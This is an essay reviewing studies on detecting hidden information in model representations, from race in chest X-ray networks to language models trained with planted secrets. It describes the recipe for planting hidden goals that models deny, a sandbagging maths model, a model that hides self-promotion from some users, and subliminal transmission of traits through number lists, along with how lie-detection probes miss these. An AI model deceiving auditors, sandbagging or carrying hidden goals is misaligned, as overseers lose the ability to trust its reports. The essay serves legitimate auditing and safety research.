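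Deleting single numbers is the wrong way to remove the information, so the experiment doesn't show that removal is impossible. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (2025) compared this method with removing directions, each a weighted mixture of all the numbers, on photographs of faces. Replacing 100 of the 512 numbers lowered a linear probe's accuracy for race from 71.4 to 70.9 per cent, while removing ten well-chosen directions lowered it to 19.1 per cent. But those probes were linear too, and the X-ray results show that an MLP might still find much of the information.

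Developers can also alter the X-ray before the network receives it. Sutariya and Petersen trained disease networks on 34,400 Boston X-rays, one per patient, prepared in different ways. Masking blanked out everything except the lungs and a margin around them. Cropping cut the image down to a rectangle containing the lungs. The third method, known as CLAHE, evened out the contrast in small tiles. The researchers then froze each network, trained a race classifier on it, and tested race and disease prediction in Boston and on Stanford X-rays:

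| Preparation | Race, Boston | Race, Stanford | Disease, Boston | Disease, Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.639 | 0.623 | 0.764 | 0.742 |
| Masking | 0.630 | 0.566 | 0.759 | 0.696 |
| Cropping | 0.641 | 0.593 | 0.763 | 0.738 |
| CLAHE | 0.642 | 0.624 | 0.765 | 0.738 |

Sutariya and Petersen recommend cropping because it lowered the race score at Stanford and hardly affected diagnosis. But in Boston the race score didn't fall. They used the Stanford images only for testing, so the race classifier had learned from Boston patients. Its lower score at Stanford may mean that the cropped representations contain less information about race there, or only that what the classifier had learned in Boston transferred less well. Training a classifier on Stanford patients could show which explanation is right. Masking produced the lowest race score but clearly worsened diagnosis, and it did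 not reduce the average difference in diagnostic AUROC between racial groups at Stanford (0.079 with masking, 0.078 without).

### Whether the model can reach what the stronger probe finds

A developer could reply that the MLP's success is irrelevant if the network's output layer is linear, because such a layer can only compute a weighted sum and can't use a pattern that takes an MLP to detect. Kim and colleagues similarly limit their claims, describing what they measured as linear use.

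The reply is persuasive when the representation is frozen, the output layer is linear and nobody will use the representation for anything else. After successful linear erasure, no weighted sum can give men a higher average score than women in the data used to fit the eraser. Even then, the scores may be more spread out in one group, so a fixed threshold flags more of its patients. The reply also addresses what one output can use rather than what the model encodes.

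It fails for the MLP disease classifiers that Askari and Golnari trained on their erased representations. These classifiers had twice as many hidden units as the probe that identified sex, so they could compute anything the probe computed if doing so helped them fit the disease labels.

Fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on a new task, removes the other condition. It changes the layers below the output, so it can turn a nonlinear trace into one that a weighted sum can use. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned RAD-DINO once, using a method that adds a few trainable weights. A measure of how many directions the representation effectively uses, on a scale up to 1, fell from 0.514 to 0.152. They don't claim to know how this affects the model's use of race or sex, but a representation that has changed this much has to be probed again.

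Reuse matters most for foundation models, whose developers can't control what outsiders train on the representations. An auditor can reasonably give most weight to linear probes when she is testing a single product with a frozen network and a linear output layer. If other people will build on the representation, she has to assume that someone will train an MLP on it.

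## Experiments with planted secrets: how often probes miss what is there

When an MLP finds something that a linear probe missed, researchers learn that a miss happened but not how common misses are. Nobody has a full list of what a chest X-ray model encodes, and an encoding that every probe misses would not appear on a list built from probe results. To measure a miss rate, researchers can train a secret into a language model and test whether a probe finds it. Because they know the secret is there, every failure to find it is a miss. Running the same test on models without secrets gives the false-alarm rate.

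### How to plant a secret

Cooney, Africa and Irving of the UK AI Security Institute made 13 such models for *Did you lie?* (2026), using seven secrets. One model assumes the user is a woman and tailors its advice accordingly. Another gives wrong answers to maths questions in English but not in other languages. Each model denies its secret when asked about it.

To plant a secret, the researchers first described it in a system prompt, the standing instructions a language model receives before a conversation. They recorded the model's answers to about 2,000 questions under that prompt and had a second model tidy up the answers. They then trained the original model on the tidied answers without the prompt. After this training, the model behaves as if it still had the prompt.

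Cooney and colleagues also had to check that the models had learned the secret as a belief. A model trained to say that the sky is green may have learned only to produce those words, in which case a lie detector would have no lie to detect. They therefore read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, and kept only answers in which the reasoning mentioned the secret. They also set tasks unlike those in the training data. To translate "Yesterday I went to the bakery" into French, for example, a model must choose between the masculine *allé* and the feminine *allée*. On such tasks, the gender models built on the newer of two base models acted on the planted belief 78 per cent of the time.

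Cooney and colleagues acknowledge a limitation of this check. Showing that a model holds a belief it denies is already a form of lie detection, so the method can only supply secrets that are detectable in some setting. Any miss rate measured on those secrets therefore excludes any that no method can find.

The detectors did badly on the planted secrets. Two kinds of probe and a classifier based on output probabilities had a median balanced accuracy of 0.50 to 0.65, where 0.50 is guessing, compared with 0.81 to 0.85 on models that had simply been told to lie. Part of the problem was the cut-off. One probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.52 but an AUROC of 0.75, so it often ranked lies above honest answers, but a cut-off chosen on unrelated text failed to separate them.

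### Eight hidden goals

Four months later, probes did much better on the same secrets. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) tested probes on seven of the institute's models and an eighth, which steers some customers towards a fictional cloud company called Bird Labs. They trained their probes on about 163,000 transcripts, half of them containing a false statement. In nearly all of these, the transcript itself or common knowledge shows which statements are false. Their most flexible probe is a small transformer that reads six of the model's layers over the whole last exchange.

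They then asked each model whether it had a particular hidden goal. A model lies if it denies its own goal, but is honest if it denies another model's. The two denials can be worded identically, so a reader of the transcript cannot tell them apart. The researchers removed the chain of thought, added the question "Did you respond truthfully?", and compared the probe's score for the answer "Yes" with its score for "No". The AUROCs in the table below compare each model's lies with its own honest denials. The last column gives the AUROC when the conversation already contains an example of the secret behaviour.

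| Secret | AUROC | Lies caught with 2% false alarms | AUROC after an example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotes Bird Labs | 0.997 | 94% | 1.000 |
| Deflects requests that harm animals | 0.935 | 50% | 0.977 |
| Flatters certain researchers | 0.913 | 42% | 0.987 |
| Invents citations | 0.913 | 37% | 0.988 |
| Promotes itself | 0.904 | 17% | 0.959 |
| Assumes the user is a man | 0.830 | 25% | 0.876 |
| Assumes the user is a woman | 0.806 | 48% | 0.927 |
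| Fails maths on purpose | 0.626 | 5% | 0.927 |

The first five secrets are usually quoted as successes, with AUROCs from 90.4 to 99.7 per cent, but a probe with a high AUROC can still miss many lies. With a cut-off that wrongly flags at most 2 per cent of honest denials, the probe detected a median of 40 per cent of the lies, and only 17 per cent of those from the self-promoting model, which is one of the five.

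The two gender models clearly contained the information. Hollinsworth and colleagues also used an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal numbers. It scored 0.99 and 0.98 on these two models, though it had the advantage of reading all 64 layers. A much simpler method, which compared the probabilities the model gave to admitting and to denying the lie after the question about truthfulness, scored 0.97 and 0.96. Its median score over all eight models was 0.91, the same as the probe's. The secrets were therefore not very hard to detect, but the probe still missed many of the lies.

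The probe failed most clearly on the maths model, catching only 13 of its 282 lies. When the researchers gave the model a maths question and let it answer wrongly before asking about the goal, the AUROC rose from 63 to 93 per cent. They conclude that the probe had been working properly and that the model did not necessarily believe it had the goal until it had an example in its context. They also suspect that the model's phrasing contributed to the failure, since its reasoning tends to include the phrase "I am trained to" underperform, whereas other models' reasoning presents the secret as plain fact.

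I find this only partly convincing. The researchers had kept only lies whose chain of thought revealed the goal, and the activation oracle reached 0.80 on the same material, so some of the information was present before any example. The example also puts a wrong answer into the transcript, and the probe had been trained on falsehoods that a transcript exposes. More generally, if a failed reading counts as evidence that the model held no belief, then no result can count as a miss, and nobody can measure the probe's miss rate.

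The Bird Labs model shows that a null result can depend heavily on where the auditor tests. The model's system prompt specifies whether the user is a paying business or on the free tier. The model recommended Bird Labs in 158 of 159 answers to businesses about graphics chips, but never to free users. It denies to both groups that it has a goal of promoting Bird Labs. On the free tier, the probe caught only 2 per cent of these denials, and its AUROC was 75 per cent instead of 99.7. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model doesn't have the goal when it talks to free users, which would mean the probe was right not to flag the denials. But an auditor who tested only the free tier would have cleared a model that misleads business customers who ask about chips.

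The miss rate also depends on the probe. On the seven secrets used in both tests, the institute's best probe had a median AUROC of 0.75, and the newer probe had 0.94. The tests differed in several ways, but the newer probe's more elaborate design explains at least about half of the improvement. An auditor who found nothing with the institute's probe in June would therefore have had weaker evidence that the model had no hidden encoding than she probably thought.

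### A probe trained where two labels coincide

A probe can also fail because of the examples used to train it. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), Jayabahu gave language models a secret bit, 0 or 1, and trained some of them to report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. He fitted a linear probe for the true bit only on conversations with allies, then tested it on conversations with rivals.

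One model lied to rivals every time, and a probe trained only on its conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 on its conversations with rivals. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same test data, so the true bit was still linearly recoverable. With allies, the true bit always matches the answer the model is supposed to give, so the training labels can't determine which of the two the probe learns. With rivals, the two are opposites, so a probe that has learned the answer gets the truth exactly backwards. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing.

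An AUROC of 0.006 becomes 0.994 when the scores are reversed, so it is not a null result. But suppose an auditor tests the probe on an equal mixture of allies and rivals, and the probe's score depends only on the answer. When the true bit is 1, allies score high and rivals score low, and when it is 0, the reverse happens. Either way, half the conversations score high and half score low, so the AUROC is 0.5. The auditor would see an ordinary null result for a bit that another linear probe reads perfectly.

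The usual safeguard, testing on held-out data of the same kind, does not catch the problem. In another of Jayabahu's experiments, two probes were 100 per cent accurate on new conversations with allies, but on the same conversations with rivals, one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986. His experiments have limits. The main ones state the bit in the prompt, so the probe may be reading a copy of the input, and the successful probe had about twice as many training examples as the failed one. He also did not test whether the models use the information.

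Medical data can produce a similar coincidence. In Lotfinia and colleagues' test set, all the Hispanic patients came from one hospital. If a probe has partly learned to recognise the hospital, its failure at other hospitals is weak evidence that the network does not encode ethnicity.

Some null results are correct, and a good control can support them. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a small language model whether conclusions followed from premises. The model answered "yes" all 1,200 times, although half the conclusions did not follow. A linear probe still separated the conclusions that followed from those that did not, with an AUROC of 0.96. They then asked the model where an ant would end up after a series of moves on a grid. The probe scored 0.58 on long paths, which they judged too hard for the model to follow without writing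 out steps, and 0.70 on short paths. The short-path score shows that the method can detect this kind of knowledge when the model has some, which makes the near-null result on long paths more believable.

### A preference hidden in lists of numbers

In subliminal learning, the secret is in the training data, but people who read the data don't find it. Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025. They told one language model, the teacher, that it loved owls, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed every reply that contained anything but numbers, then trained a second copy of the same model, the student, on the rest. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it said "owl" more often than before the training. They found the same effect with harmful tendencies instead of a favourite animal, and with computer code instead of numbers.

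Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment with 10,000 number lists per trait. In the most extreme case, a student trained on lists from a teacher with a planted preference for Donald Trump named him as its favourite politician in about 78 per cent of answers, compared with about 0.06 per cent for a control student whose teacher had no planted preference. The effect varied greatly. For some animals, training on lists from a teacher that preferred the animal made the student less likely to choose it, and one of the three models hardly responded to the training.

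They also trained a linear classifier to distinguish a panda-loving teacher's lists from ordinary lists. Its AUROC was 0.53, which they regard as near chance, although students did pick up the preference for pandas. But this AUROC measures how well the classifier separates individual lists, and a signal too weak to classify one list could still be clear across a whole collection. If 0.53 reflects a real difference, it corresponds to about 0.1 standard deviations, and the average scores of two collections of 10,000 lists would differ by about seven standard errors.

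Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found direct evidence that some of the signal is simple. They replaced the teacher's lists with numbers drawn at random, keeping only how often each number occurs. These lists still passed on 40 to 92 per cent of the preference in one family of small models, but only 5 to 36 per cent in another. A reader would not notice such frequencies, but they are easy to tabulate, much like the counts of grey shades that predict race in X-rays.

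Teacher and student normally have to share a base model, so that both start from the same trained weights. Cloud and colleagues argue mathematically that, in this case, a small training step towards the teacher's outputs also tends to move the student towards the teacher in other respects. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports tests of transfer between two unrelated models, Qwen and OLMo. A Qwen student named cats in 2.0 per cent of answers before training on numbers from a cat-loving OLMo teacher, and in 1.2 per cent afterwards. With an OLMo student and a Qwen teacher, the rate went from 1.5 to 1.7 per cent.

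A shared base model makes the effect far stronger, but a weak effect can occur without one. Tang and colleagues compared students with control students trained on neutral numbers. When teacher and student were the same model, 97 per cent of students showed a stronger preference than any control, with a typical gain of 35 percentage points. When the two models had different starting weights and had seen their data in a different order, 19 per cent did, with a typical gain of 0.8 points.

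An auditor who only questions the student may miss the trait as well. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a student model on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves. The student mentioned wolves in 50 per cent of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 13 per cent with no system prompt. They consider this transfer of the trait a fragile by-product of LoRA, a cheap method that trains a small add-on instead of the whole model, and it vanished when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues did get the transfer when training all the weights, so LoRA is not essential.

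X-rays and number lists both carry information that people reading them do not see, but ordinary classifiers easily detect race in X-rays, even at new hospitals. The signal in the numbers mostly affects models closely related to the one that wrote them, and the one linear classifier tested on single lists found almost nothing. Race is also labelled for each patient, while someone checking a collection of numbers may not know which trait to look for. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) notes that several of the proposed defences require knowing the trait in advance.

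Inspecting the trained student can work much better than inspecting the numbers. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, planted preferences for animals and colours in a model that handles both text and images. Of 56 students trained only on numbers, 53 came to represent unrelated pictures as slightly more like their trait. The researchers measured how strongly the change in each student's weights pointed towards each of 12,688 English words. The planted trait ranked first for 24 of 30 students and in the top ten for all 30, including the colour students, whose colour hardly appeared in pictures generated with their help. The same measure perfectly separated students with a planted trait from those without one, though only ten students had none.

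This method requires the weights from before the secret was planted and looks for what training added, so it can miss an encoding that was there from the start. It might find very little for race in X-rays, because the photograph network already encoded race and disease training hardly strengthened that encoding.

### From a miss rate to a probability

If the five high scores in *Telling FIBS* count as detections and the other three as misses, the probe has a detection rate of 5/8. Suppose also that it never raises a false alarm. An auditor who starts out thinking it 50 per cent likely that a model has a secret, and whose probe finds nothing, should then multiply the odds by the miss rate:

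1 × 3/8 = 3/8, which is a probability of 3/11, or about 27 per cent.

On these assumptions a null result is worth having, but it leaves more than one chance in four that the model has a secret.

The figure of 27 per cent depends heavily on the AUROC at which a secret counts as detected. It assumes a threshold of 0.90, which five of the eight secrets meet. At 0.80, seven do, and the probability of a secret after a null result falls to 11 per cent. At 0.95, only Bird Labs does, and the probability rises to 47 per cent. The experiment doesn't favour any of these thresholds, because it measured how well the probe ranks single denials and didn't test whether it can classify a whole model. Averaging the scores from many questions about the same goal should help, but only if the auditor has already thought of the right goal.

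Eight is also a very small number of models. Even if they were a random sample, the 95 per cent confidence interval for a rate of 5/8 would run from 24 to 91 per cent, and the probability that a model has a secret after a null result could range from 8 to 43 per cent. The models are also closely related, so they give less information than eight independent cases would. All eight are LoRA add-ons to one base model, seven came from the same training recipe, and two have the same secret with the sexes swapped.

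The assumption that the probe raises no false alarms has hardly been tested. The closest case to a model without a secret is the Bird Labs model on the free tier. Its AUROC of 0.75 is higher than the 0.63 of the maths model, which does have a secret, so any threshold low enough to flag the maths model would also flag the free-tier model. If the probe wrongly flagged a quarter of models without secrets, a null result would leave the probability of a secret at 33 per cent instead of 27.

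Testing more models of the same kind would narrow the interval but would not make the rate apply to race in X-rays. Researchers chose these secrets, wrote them down in words, trained them in on purpose and kept the lies that were revealed in a chain of thought. Such secrets may be unusually easy to find. But the probe had to recognise lies about goals that were absent from its training data, whereas a race probe learns from thousands of patients with recorded race. The race probe's task is easier, so its miss rate could be much lower than 3/8.

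To estimate a probe's detection rate to within 10 percentage points, researchers would need about 90 independent models. The encodings in those models would also have to be a random sample of the encodings that ordinary training produces, and nobody has a list of those.
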